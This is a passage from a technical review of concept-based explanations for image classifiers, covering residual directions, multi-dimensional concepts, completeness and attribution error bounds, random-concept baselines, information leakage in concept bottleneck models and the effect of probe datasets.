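| Birds, ordinary ResNet-18 | 26.6% | over 80% (32 directions) |

Six labels were enough for the first task. Sky, trees and buildings counted towards "outdoor", and floors, walls and ceilings towards "indoor".

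To find out how high these figures could go, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the full activations. It matched the network's predictions on 97.7% of images for two classes and 78.0% for 16. The activations completely determine the network's prediction, so the missing 22% reflects the limits of a linear classifier trained on 11,839 images from a different dataset, not a lack of information in the activations. For 16 classes, the labels alone achieve about 59% of what this classifier did.

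The share of the network's predictions that the labels reproduced averaged 46.2% but varied widely between scenes. The labels reproduced 99.0% of its "home/hotel" predictions, 14.2% of its "workplace" predictions, and none of its predictions for seven of the 16 groups. Many ADE20K images show homes, so an explanation that classifies most rooms as homes does well on the dataset. The average would probably be lower with a more even mix of images.

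The same problem appeared when the explanation covered all 365 scenes and used the 660 concepts of Zhou and colleagues. The network predicted 121 scenes more than 25 times each. For 46 of these, including "arcade", the explanation based on labeled concepts never matched the network's prediction. It matched more than 80% of the predictions for only eight scenes, including bedrooms, kitchens and bathrooms. Bedrooms are therefore an unusually easy case, and an explanation that works for them may fail for most other scenes. Even with 32 unnamed directions added, the explanation matched only a little over 65% of all predictions, and with 64 it matched a little over 70%.

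The unnamed directions can suggest concepts that the vocabulary lacks. Ramaswamy and colleagues looked at the images with the highest activation along each direction and found castle-like buildings, golf courses and shop windows. Some directions for the group of indoor cultural places were less useful because their top images showed one kind of place, such as galleries, which only restates the class. Heatmaps for the remainder overlapped less with the labelled objects than heatmaps for the whole network did (6.5% compared with 8.8% on average), which suggests that part of the remainder concerns the objects' surroundings.

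The residual can be large even when it consists of only a few directions. In the 16-class task, eight directions raised the match by nearly 30 percentage points. Ramaswamy and colleagues warn that someone could misuse their method by citing a low number of directions as proof that a model is easy to interpret.

The concept bottleneck model predicts the species from its concept scores alone, so it has no residual with respect to those scores. Surprisingly, the labels for the same kinds of attribute reproduced only 29.4% of its predictions. Ramaswamy and colleagues think the difference arises because the scores are continuous numbers, which can carry information beyond whether an attribute is present. This is known as leakage. Of the ten attributes with the largest weights for each species, the model and the explanation based on labels shared only two on average.

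Ramaswamy and colleagues also cite 65.9% as the share that Interpretable Basis Decomposition explains. In the original paper, it is the residual.

### Concepts with more than one dimension

Both methods need labelled concepts. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) instead finds concepts in the activations and allows each concept to have several dimensions. A single direction can represent "more wheel" or "less wheel", but wheels also vary in size, angle and style. A subspace, such as a plane, can represent these variations too.

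Their method gathers the activation vectors from many positions in many images and groups them by sparse subspace clustering, which expresses each vector as a combination of as few of the others as possible. These combinations tend to use only vectors from the same plane, so the vectors in each plane form a group. The method then finds each group's main directions, which span the concept's subspace.

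The concepts together rarely span the whole activation space. Vielhaben and colleagues treat the orthogonal complement, which contains everything perpendicular to all the concepts, as one more component. Any activation vector is then exactly the sum of its parts in the concepts and its part in the complement. Because the last layer is linear, the contributions of these parts add up to the class score minus its bias term.

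For example, suppose a layer has three numbers, where the first two span the concept "bedding" and the third is left over. The weights for "bedroom" are (1, 0.5, 0.2) and the constant is 0.4. An image with activations (2, 1, 3) gets 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5 from bedding and 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 from the leftover direction. Adding the constant gives 3.5, which equals the network's score for "bedroom".

Contributions are well defined only if there is one way to divide the activations among the concepts. This requires the concepts to be linearly independent as a whole. Vielhaben and colleagues assume a weaker condition, that no two concepts share a direction, and report that it always held in their experiments. But three different lines in a plane also meet this condition, and there are many ways to write a vector in the plane as a sum along them. Independence as a whole is likely when the concepts take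 up a small part of a large space, as they did in most of the experiments.

To measure how much of a class the concepts cover, Vielhaben and colleagues compare the part of the weights in the complement, w⊥, with the full weights:

η = 1 − |w⊥|² / |w|²

This score uses only the weights, whereas the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues uses accuracy on images. In the example, |w|² is 1 + 0.25 + 0.04 = 1.29, so η = 1 − 0.04/1.29 = 0.97. The leftover direction still supplies 0.6 of the 3.1 points that come from the activations, or 19%, because this image has a high activation there. A high η for the class therefore does not guarantee a small residual in every image.

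Vielhaben and colleagues tested the method on ten ImageNet classes. It needed an average of 4.8 concepts per class to reach an η of 0.5, compared with 146.7 for PCA, where each concept is a single direction. They conclude that multi-dimensional concepts make explanations more concise. But their concepts had 44 dimensions on average, so a class needed about 210 directions in total, more than with PCA. Readers have fewer concepts to examine, but each one is broader and harder to summarize.

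An η of 0.5 also leaves half of the squared length of the weights in the complement. In an explanation of "police van", the complement covered mainly the background and was the only component that lowered the score. The size of the complement depends heavily on how the network was trained. With five concepts for the class "beach wagon", η was 0.89 for a standard ResNet-50 but 0.49 for the same architecture trained with a newer procedure. Across the ten classes, 30 concepts covered less in the newer version than three concepts covered in the standard one.

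HU-MCD (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) is a successor designed to make multi-dimensional concepts easier for people to understand. Kůr and colleagues show that their general framework, published in September 2026, can describe the concepts of both HU-MCD and the original method. The framework also covers methods that discard the leftover part, and it limits the size of the resulting error.

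### From reconstruction error to completeness

The framework treats a concept set as a pair of functions. An encoder E turns the activations into concept scores, and a decoder D turns the scores back into approximate activations. With the network again written as f = g ∘ h, there are three errors to compare, each a root mean square over the images.

- The reconstruction error (RE) is the difference between the original and the decoded activations.
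- The fidelity error (FE) is the difference between the network's original output and its output when the later layers g receive the decoded activations.
- The model completeness error (MCE) is the smallest error that any function could achieve in predicting the original output from the concept scores.

Kůr and colleagues prove that MCE ≤ FE ≤ L × RE, where L is a limit on how much g can magnify a change in the activations.

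The left-hand inequality follows from the definitions. One way to predict the output from the concept scores is to decode them and then apply g, which gives an error of FE. The best possible method can't do worse than this, and it may do better. For example, if the decoder makes all activations twice as large as they should be, FE is high, but another function could correct the scaling because the scores still contain the information.

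The right-hand inequality follows from the definition of L. If an image's decoded activations differ from the originals by a distance d, the outputs differ by at most L × d. This holds for every image, so it also holds for the root mean square over all images, which gives FE ≤ L × RE.

If the reconstruction is perfect, all three errors are zero, so a method that only tries to reconstruct activations can still produce a complete concept set. However, a complete set does not need to reconstruct the activations perfectly, because the later layers may ignore the part that is missing.

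Decoder errors of the same size can change a score by the full limit or not at all. If the bedroom score is 3z₁ + 4z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are activations, its L is the length of the weight vector (3, 4), which is 5. If the decoder is wrong by 0.3 in z₁ and 0.4 in z₂, the distance is 0.5 and the score changes by 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5, which equals the limit of 5 × 0.5. If it is wrong by 0.4 and −0.3, the distance is again 0.5, but the score changes by 1.2 − 1.2 = 0.

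### Three ways to credit a concept

The same framework explains when concept contributions add up. Kůr and colleagues consider three rules for calculating these contributions. Insertion starts with all concept scores at zero, sets one to its actual value and measures how much the output rises. Occlusion starts with all scores at their actual values, sets one to zero and measures how much the output falls. Gradient-times-input multiplies each concept's score by the slope of the output with respect to that score.

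All three rules use the decoded head, which is the decoder followed by the later layers. The table compares a linear head, 1 + 3 × bed + 2 × lamp, with a curved one, 1 + (bed + lamp)², for an image with a bed score of 2 and a lamp score of 1. Both heads have a baseline of 1. The linear head outputs 9 and the curved one outputs 10.

| Rule | Linear: bed, lamp | Linear: total with baseline | Curved: bed, lamp | Curved: total with baseline |
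|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 6, 2 | 9 | 4, 1 | 6 |
| Occlusion | 6, 2 | 9 | 8, 5 | 14 |
| Gradient-times-input | 6, 2 | 9 | 12, 6 | 19 |

With the linear head, the bed adds 3 × 2 = 6 whether or not there is a lamp, and the slope is 3 everywhere. All three rules give the same contributions, which add up to the output. Mathematicians call such a head affine, meaning linear apart from a constant. With the curved head, the bed adds 4 when there is no lamp and 8 when there is one, so insertion and occlusion give different contributions. The slope at the image is 6, so gradient-times-input gives the bed 12 points.

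The additivity error is the absolute difference between the total and the decoded head's output. Here it is 4 for insertion, 4 for occlusion and 9 for gradient-times-input. Kůr and colleagues prove that it can't exceed M times the squared length of an image's concept score vector, where M is an upper bound on how fast the slopes change. For the curved head, M is 4 and the squared length is 2² + 1² = 5, so the error can be at most 20.

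When the additivity error is zero, the contributions add up to the output computed from the decoded activations, but that output may differ from the network's own. If the network gave the photograph a score of 9.5, the linear explanation would account for 9 and leave 0.5 unexplained. The attribution error is at most the sum of the fidelity error and the additivity error, and it equals the fidelity error if the decoded head is affine.

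Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery avoids both errors by keeping the complement, which makes the reconstruction exact, and by working at the last layer, which is affine. Many other methods have a linear decoder, so their contributions also add up at the last layer. This holds only for class scores, because converting them to probabilities is nonlinear. The contributions therefore do not generally add up to a probability such as "90% bedroom".

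### How tight the limits are

Kůr and colleagues tested five methods of finding concepts in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet: PCA, non-negative factorisation, k-means clustering, a sparse autoencoder and an autoencoder with a nonlinear decoder. Each method found 5, 25 and 50 concepts at two places in the network, just before the final layer and just after the last block of convolutional layers. They repeated everything three times with different random seeds, each time fitting the methods on half of 25,000 images and measuring the errors on the other half.

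The limits held in every case but were not tight. The fidelity error was 25% to 27% of L × RE before the final layer and 9% to 11% after the last convolutional block. The method and the number of concepts made little difference.

The two-activation example above shows one reason the fidelity error was below the limit. The limit assumes that the reconstruction is wrong in the direction that affects the output most, but the actual errors were spread over many directions. This alone reduced the fidelity error to about 26% of the limit. The network also averages over the 49 positions after the last convolutional block, so errors at different positions partly cancelled out. This reduced the fidelity error to about 38% of its remaining size, or about 10% of the limit (0.26 × 0.38 ≈ 0.10).

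One can measure the fidelity error directly by running the later layers on the decoded activations, so the limit is more useful for explaining why reducing the reconstruction error tends to make a concept set more complete. L is known here only because everything after the chosen layers was affine. For earlier layers, one would have to estimate L, and the usual method, multiplying the limits of the separate layers, can greatly overestimate it.

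For the four methods with linear or affine decoders, the three rules agreed as predicted. The contributions added up to the decoded score with an error of less than 0.00002. But the decoded score differed from the network's score for the predicted class by about 6. This is a large error, because the network assigns a class about 400 times the probability of another class that scores 6 points lower. A reader who checked only that the contributions added up to the decoded score would miss it.

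The upper limit on the attribution error was almost useless for the nonlinear decoder. It ranged from about 1,700 to 2,700 points, while the actual errors work out to roughly 4 to 8. Kůr and colleagues could only estimate M by sampling, which tends to make it too low, so the true limit may be even higher.

A low attribution error was not always a good sign either. With the nonlinear decoder and more concepts, the attribution error for occlusion fell below the fidelity error. The contributions did not add up to the decoded score, which itself differed from the network's score, but these two errors partly cancelled.

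### What sparse autoencoders leave out

The sparse autoencoder in this test had at most 50 concepts. Researchers usually train much larger ones, often with more concepts than the layer has dimensions. Because autoencoders are trained to reduce reconstruction error, a larger one should leave less of the activations unexplained, but it may still miss concepts that people care about.

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with concept bottleneck models on the image networks ResNet-50, a vision transformer and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. The autoencoders had twice as many directions as the layer had dimensions, and about 0.5% of them were active per image.

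Rocchi and colleagues used two measures. R² is the share of the variation in the bottleneck's concept scores that a linear formula can predict from the autoencoder's scores. Coverage is the share of the concept vectors' squared length that one can rebuild by adding up the autoencoder's directions in positive amounts, with a penalty for using many directions. For comparison, they also used untrained autoencoders with random weights.

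| Images and network | R², trained | R², untrained | Coverage, trained | Coverage, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet, ViT | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| ImageNet, DINOv2 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Birds, ViT | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Birds, DINOv2 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.74 |

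On ImageNet, the trained autoencoders left 23% to 29% of the variation in the concept scores unexplained. Some of this may be due to the linear formula rather than to missing concepts. The results for birds look better, but untrained autoencoders did almost as well, so a high R² on that dataset is weak evidence of what an autoencoder has learned.

Coverage was much higher without training, because random directions are spread across the space and a positive combination of them can come close to almost any concept vector. Rocchi and colleagues therefore advise against relying on coverage alone. Allowing more of the autoencoder's directions to be active for each image raised both coverage and R², but individual directions then resembled single concepts less closely, which can make the autoencoder harder to interpret.

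Rocchi and colleagues also point out that many different sets of directions can reconstruct the same activations equally well. Small changes in the size, sparsity or starting weights of an autoencoder can produce very different concepts with a similar reconstruction error. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the right concepts.

Kůr and colleagues state the same limit for their own results, which concern how well the concepts recover the output and whether the contributions add up. A separate test is needed to find out whether the concepts mean anything to people. In the linear example, one could replace the bed and lamp scores with their sum, 3, and their difference, 1. These contain the same information, so the reconstruction, fidelity and model completeness errors stay the same. The contributions still add up to 9, with 1 from the baseline, 7.5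 from the sum and 0.5 from the difference. But neither "bed plus lamp" nor "bed minus lamp" is something a person would see in a bedroom.

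## Why a meaningless concept set can score as complete

Like "bed minus lamp", a random direction means nothing to people but still carries information about the activations. With scores for enough such directions, a classifier can recover the original activations and predict the network's output. A set of random directions can therefore reach a high completeness score even though it contains no concepts.

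### Inverting a random projection

Suppose a layer produces only two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and the network's bedroom score is 3a₁ + 4a₂. A researcher draws two directions at random, (2, 1) and (1, 3), and computes a score for each:

c₁ = 2a₁ + a₂

c₂ = a₁ + 3a₂

She calls the first score "armchair" and the second "lamp", though neither direction has anything to do with furniture. Solving the two equations gives a₁ = (3c₁ − c₂)/5 and a₂ = (2c₂ − c₁)/5. Substituting these into the bedroom score gives c₁ + c₂. For an image with activations (1, 2), "armchair" is 4 and "lamp" is 7. Their sum, 11, equals the network's score, 3 × 1 + 4 × 2.

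The two scores determine the bedroom score and their contributions add up to it, so the set has both model completeness and attribution completeness. The set would be equally complete for any other class, since every class score depends on the same two activations. Almost any other pair of directions would work too, because the inversion fails only if both lie on the same line, which practically never happens with random directions.

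Schmalwasser and colleagues prove a general version. A real layer has hundreds or thousands of activations, but these may vary along only a few independent directions. If there are m such directions, one can write the activations as a = Uz, where z holds m numbers and the columns of the matrix U are the directions. Multiplying by a random matrix P with K rows gives K concept scores, c = Pa = PUz. If K is at least m, the columns of PU are independent with probability 1, so its pseudoinverse (PU)⁺ recovers z exactly. This gives

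a = U(PU)⁺c,

and the network's own last layer then turns a into the original prediction. If 2,048 activations varied along only 100 directions, 100 random concepts would be enough.

Real activations probably lie near a curved surface rather than in a flat subspace. For this case, Schmalwasser and colleagues use a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem that random projections roughly preserve the distances between points. The number of projections needed grows in proportion to the dimension of the surface, but only with the logarithm of the number of activations. If images with different activations still have different concept scores, a sufficiently flexible classifier can learn to undo the projection. A researcher can't use the theorem to calculate how many concepts are too many, because it leaves out a constant and the number also grows with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted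 distortion. For a distortion of 10%, 1/ε² is already 100.

At the last layer, the exact inversion applies to methods that use the plain products, including most bottlenecks built on a trained network. It doesn't apply to the original score of Yeh and colleagues, which discards weak products and the overall size of the rest.

### Random phrases against named concepts

To test the argument, Schmalwasser and colleagues fixed random concept vectors and trained only a linear classifier on the resulting scores. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CUB-200's bird photographs and Elements, a dataset of artificial images of coloured and textured shapes. As they added random vectors, accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck, and a linear decoder reconstructed the activations more closely. Models with named concepts from Broden, ConceptNet or GPT-3.5 did only slightly better than models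 with the same number of random vectors.

In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) report a similar comparison using CLIP, which represents each image as 512 numbers. Their random concepts were English dictionary phrases unrelated to the task. The table compares these with concepts that a language model wrote for each task. The last two columns give completeness scores calculated from their reported accuracies, using the classifier with no bottleneck as the model to reproduce.

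| Images | Number of concepts | Accuracy, random phrases | Accuracy, written concepts | Accuracy, no bottleneck | Completeness, random | Completeness, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.20% | 90.93% | 94.59% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.50% | 70.98% | 77.53% | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| UCF-101 (actions) | 202 | 79.15% | 84.62% | 95.00% | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 400 | 52.23% | 65.13% | 71.68% | 0.73 | 0.91 |
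| TinyImageNet | 400 | 68.78% | 69.86% | 75.25% | 0.91 | 0.93 |

On CIFAR-10, a set of 60 irrelevant phrases has a completeness of 0.94. On CIFAR-100, concepts from ConceptNet had an accuracy of 68.98%, barely better than random phrases. These results may also help explain why Oikarinen and colleagues lost so little accuracy on scenes when they used ConceptNet's list.

On birds, however, the written concepts were ahead by nearly 13 percentage points. Phrases about plumage probably lie along the directions CLIP uses to tell birds apart, while dictionary phrases mostly don't. Even this gap doesn't show that each score measures the feature it is named after. Wang and Paschke's own model used "orange streaks" to classify a photo of a belted kingfisher, though the photo showed none.

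### Two causes of wrong concept scores

Schmalwasser and colleagues define faithfulness without reference to the final prediction, because accuracy doesn't show whether a score called "striped" responds to stripes. They call a set of concept vectors faithful if its scores match the true concepts as closely as possible on the task's images. They examine two reasons a set may fall short: the probe images may look unlike the task's images, or a vision-language model such as CLIP may make systematic errors in labelling the concepts.

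Elements makes it possible to test both, because the true shape, colour and texture of every object are known. The task was to assign a single object to one of 36 classes. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained concept vectors on various kinds of labelled images, then used two classifiers to predict the class. One learned from the concept scores, and the other applied a fixed rule that would give the correct class if the scores were correct.

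| Images and labels used for the concepts | Concept accuracy on the task | Class accuracy, learned classifier | Class accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Visually different images, such as abstract patterns | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
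| Task images, 25% of labels wrong at random | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The learned classifier was almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy does not reveal poor concept detection. With Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, the fixed rule did little better than guessing (0.03). Grounding DINO rarely detected these concepts, perhaps because it was trained on natural images and not shapes on a white background. Its concept accuracy was still 0.85 because each object has only one colour, and a detector that misses that colour can still be right that the others are absent.

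To assess whether probe images suit a task, Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a measure that needs no concept labels from the task. They train a classifier to tell the activations of probe images from those of task images. If the classifier's error rate is ε, the estimated divergence is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. The divergence correlated with the loss of concept accuracy at over 0.9 on Elements and over 0.85 in a comparison of bird photographs with Broden. A theorem also limits the error on the task to the error on the probe images plus half the divergence and some smaller terms. However, a classifier error rate of 10% adds 0.8 to this limit, which makes the limit of little use because the task error can't exceed 1. The measure is therefore better for comparing probe datasets than for guaranteeing that one is good enough.

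Wrong labels do most harm when the errors follow a pattern in the images. A labeller that marks "boat" wherever there is water teaches the concept vector to detect water. In the analysis, the training solution stays optimal for the true concepts if the errors are uncorrelated with the network's activations:

E[(label given − true label) × activation] = 0 for every concept and activation.

Randomly swapping "present" and "absent" doesn't quite meet this condition, because the errors depend on the concept. A present concept can only lose its label, and an absent one can only gain it. But equal error rates in both directions pull the scores towards the middle without changing which answer is more likely, which is probably why the concepts survived 25% wrong labels.

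Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest ranking labellers by the average correlation between their errors and the activations, where lower is better. This puts Grounding DINO (0.142) first, followed by CLIP (0.152) and DINOv3 (0.155). Accuracy under the fixed rule gives the opposite order, at 0.04, 0.54 and 0.78 respectively. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the model with Grounding DINO also used a different training method, but it gives little reason to choose a labeller by such small differences in correlation.

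### What leakage is

A concept score can be faithful and still carry information unrelated to the concept it names. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines two kinds of leakage using mutual information, I(A; B), which is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let Cᵢ be the true label of concept i, Ĉᵢ the model's score for it, and Y the class.

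- Task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y). The score tells more about the class than the true concept does.
- Inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). The score tells more about another concept j than the true concept does.

Suppose bedrooms and offices are equally common and half of each contain a lamp. Whether a room has a lamp then provides no information about whether it is a bedroom or an office. The model's lamp score is 0.9 for a bedroom with a lamp, 0.8 for an office with a lamp, 0.2 for a bedroom without one and 0.1 for an office without one. With a cutoff of 0.5, the score detects every lamp correctly. But its exact value also identifies the type of room, so the score carries 1 bit of information about the type, and a flexible classifier could recognise every bedroom from the score alone.

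Scores can also be unfaithful without task leakage. Suppose the true label for "bed" carries 0.5 bits of information about the scene, but the model's bed score responds only to wallpaper, which isn't in the concept set and carries 0.4 bits. The score doesn't detect beds, but it doesn't count as task leakage because it carries less information about the scene than the true label does.

Schmalwasser and colleagues found the same separation on Elements with two published leakage measures. Concept vectors trained on the task's own images had a concept error of zero, yet one measure, NICC, gave a leakage of 0.56 for the learned classifier. With vectors from visually different images, the concept error rose to 0.49 but NICC fell to 0.41. The other measure, an estimate of mutual information, stayed between 0.004 and 0.005 in all the cases they tested. Neither measure can replace checking whether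 the concept scores are right.

### How leakage hides a missing concept

Espinosa Zarlenga gives the example of a classifier that has to recognise reptiles without the concept "scales". Its only concepts are "four legs" and "long tail", and the images show lizards and salamanders in equal numbers. Both animals have both features, so a classifier given the true concept labels is right only half the time. If the model's tail score is slightly higher for lizards, perhaps because the network responds to scales on the tail, accuracy can rise to 100%. The concept set then appears sufficient, with "long tail" as the explanation for "reptile".

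Formally, a concept set C is complete for a task if I(Y; X | C) is close to zero, meaning that the image X adds almost no information about the class Y once the concepts are known. When this quantity is large, a model can recover the lost accuracy only through leakage, which is information from outside the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept sets are normally incomplete, since labels are expensive and nobody can list every useful concept in advance. A model therefore needs some leakage to be accurate.

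His main experiment kept 22 of the 112 bird concepts. A model trained to predict the species from the true concept labels alone, which limits leakage, identified 47.61% of the birds. A model with 500 additional unnamed activations identified 73.31%. Both detected the named concepts about equally well. Their average area under the ROC curve (the chance that an image with the concept scores higher than one without it) was 93.90% and 93.65%, so checking concept accuracy would not have revealed the difference in how they predicted species.

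Critics often object that leakage makes corrections unreliable. A user who corrects a concept may erase other information stored in its score, or the classifier may rely so heavily on the extra information that the correction has no effect. Espinosa Zarlenga's own experiments confirm the second problem. When he supplied the true concept values, several leaky models failed to improve with a set of 22 concepts. They did improve with all 112, though often less than the model with little leakage.

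To fix this, he adds a term to the training objective that penalises wrong predictions made after setting every concept to its true value. This made the unresponsive models respond to corrections. He calls leakage benign if it supplies what the concepts lack and leaves the information about each concept in a known place, where a user can change it. The first condition is that the extra part R carries the missing information, I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C), which the added term directly encourages. For the second, he relies on the hypothesis that neural networks tend to find simple solutions and that keeping each concept in one place is simpler than spreading it around.

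The other main objection is that readers can no longer follow the model's reasoning. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that critics rarely define interpretability in a way anyone could test. He compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, close to the 4.45 shared by two models without the extra activations. Without the added training term, the overlap was 2.01.

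The overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because many small weights can outweigh a few large ones. If activations are of similar size, 500 weights of 0.05 can together contribute up to five times as much as five weights of 1. Accuracy rose by almost 26 percentage points, so the unnamed activations must matter for many birds.

Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that with an incomplete set, even a model without leakage can explain its predictions only partially. This confuses two kinds of completeness. If a model has no leakage, its concepts fully account for its output, including its mistakes, but not for the bird's true species. The leaky model is more accurate, but its named concepts explain less of its output.

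Leakage is easiest to defend when the extra information has its own channel, as in the model with 500 unnamed activations, because researchers can then report it as a residual and measure its effect. When the information is inside the score for "long tail", a reader has no sign that the explanation leaves anything out.

### Limiting the number of concepts

Inverting a random projection usually requires all of its scores, so one remedy is to let each class use only a few. *VLG-CBM* (2024) introduced a measure called the number of effective concepts, which *Concept Flow Models* describes as the average number used to predict each class. *VLG-CBM* shows that even an untrained concept layer can leak information, and proposes comparing models at the same number of effective concepts, for example five.

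The two-activation example shows why this helps. Images with activations (2, 1) and (1, 3) both have an "armchair" score of 5, but their bedroom scores are 10 and 15. No classifier that uses only "armchair" can tell the two images apart. In Wang and Paschke's tests with 60 random phrases, forcing the classifier to use fewer concepts generally lowered its accuracy.

Limiting the number of concept scores works less well when the model learns them, because a single score can then carry a lot of information, like the lamp score that identified every bedroom. The limit also doesn't make the scores faithful. A VLG-CBM reached only 0.04 on Elements when it combined Grounding DINO's labels with the fixed rule. A strict limit can also exclude real concepts, since a bedroom alone has seven core concepts on Guan and colleagues' list.

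Wang and Paschke limit concepts by arranging the classes in a tree. One set of concepts separates animals from vehicles, another separates domestic animals from wild ones, and so on. They argue from theory that each step then needs about as many random concepts as an ordinary bottleneck needs in total. On CIFAR-10, the tree used about 7 effective concepts instead of 57. Accuracy with random phrases fell from 89.20% to 76.46%, while accuracy with written concepts was 91.59%. Random phrases still did far better than the 10% expected from guessing, and on TinyImageNet they came within six percentage points of the written concepts.

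### Random baselines and direct checks

The simplest safeguard is to report the accuracy of an equal number of random concepts. Wang and Paschke express the comparison as the relative gain from using meaningful ones:

(accuracy with meaningful concepts − accuracy with random concepts) / accuracy with random concepts.

For the ordinary bottleneck, the gain from using written concepts instead of random phrases is 1.9% on CIFAR-10 and 24.7% on birds. For the tree on CIFAR-10 it is 19.8%, mostly because random phrases did worse, not because written concepts did better. When the gain is small, accuracy is no evidence for the concepts, and even a large gain shows only that the chosen directions are useful, since their names may still be wrong.

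Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, test for leakage by checking whether predicted concepts are more informative than true ones. They order the concepts from least to most correlated with the class, then train simple classifiers on the first concept, the first two, and so on, once using the model's scores and once using human labels. The leakage score is the average amount by which the classifiers trained on the model's scores outperform those trained on human labels, counting shortfalls as zero and rescaled so that the maximum is 1.

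VLG-CBM's leakage varied widely, from 0.02 on birds and 0.06 on artificial 3D shapes to 0.92 on predicting the gender of celebrities from 39 attributes. The two low values are weak evidence that the model avoids leakage. On shapes, its class predictions were close to random and the concepts had little information to leak. On birds, the human labels identify the species so well that predicted scores have little room to do better.

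Debole and colleagues also compared labels from vision-language models with human labels. Grounding DINO's average precision (the share of its labels that were right) was 0.97 on birds, 0.56 on celebrities and 0.18 on shapes. Because accuracy can vary this much between kinds of image, a researcher explaining a scene classifier could run the same check on a few hundred ADE20K images before trusting labels for "bed" or "lamp".

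The models' concept scores could be poor even when their class predictions were good. On the shapes, the label-free method of Oikarinen and colleagues had a class F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.96, close to the 0.99 of a bottleneck trained on human labels. But the area under the ROC curve for its concepts was 0.31, compared with 0.99 for the model trained on human labels. Random scores would be expected to give 0.5, so the paper may use a rescaled version of this measure, but the gap between the two models is clear either way.

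Comparing vectors instead of scores can be misleading. In Schmalwasser and colleagues' test with 25% wrong labels, the learned vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.02 to the reference vectors, although their concept accuracy was 0.98. Good concept labels don't prevent leakage. Debole and colleagues compared five models on the celebrity photographs. The bottleneck they trained on human labels had the most accurate concepts but still had a leakage score of 0.41.

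## Limits set by the labelled images, the network and the reader

Even when every concept score measures what its name suggests, an explanation can use only concepts that someone has labelled, that the network can detect and that a reader can follow. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines each of these limits. The team also developed ELUDE, and for scenes they again explain a ResNet-18 trained on Places365.

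### One network, two probe datasets

"Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations" explains the same network once with ADE20K (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images), both of which are parts of Broden. The simplest of its three methods is a regression that predicts the network's output from a small number of object and part labels, as in the first step of ELUDE. The table shows the concepts with the largest weights for four scenes.

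| Scene | Concepts with ADE20K | Concepts with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Ice-hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |

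The network is the same in both columns, so the differences come from the images and their labels. The regression adds up weights for the labelled concepts in an image, so a concept without a label cannot appear in the explanation. If the network responded only to ice, a dataset without an ice label would still produce an explanation made of other objects. The same limit applies to a label that exists but never occurs in the images, because the regression has no example of its effect.

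The two datasets also show the same scenes differently. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but 0.5% of ADE20K's. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed and little of the room, so a lamp is often outside the frame.

Some of the differences may be due to chance. When several concepts occur together, this kind of regression tends to keep one and drop the rest, and a small change in the images can alter which one it keeps. Comparing explanations from two random halves of ADE20K would show how much the lists vary when the dataset stays the same, but Ramaswamy and colleagues don't report this comparison.

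Network Dissection gave similar results. Of 123 units that received a label from both ADE20K and Pascal, 60 got very different labels according to the main text, and 69 according to the appendix. One unit was labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20K and a horse detector with Pascal. Such a unit might respond to both concepts, so the researchers checked whether each label also passed the 0.04 threshold on the other dataset. Both labels passed for only 7 of the 69 units. But a rare concept can't pass this check. If a unit is active at 0.5% of positions and horses cover 0.01% of the pixels, their overlap is at most 0.02, even if the unit responds to every horse.

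For 32 concepts, the TCAV vectors computed from ADE20K and from Pascal had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, although both sets detected their concepts well (average areas under the ROC curve of 0.92 and 0.88). Schmalwasser and colleagues' test with wrong labels showed that very different vectors can give nearly the same results. Testing whether the ADE20K vector for "rock" still detects rocks in Pascal's images would be more informative than comparing the vectors.

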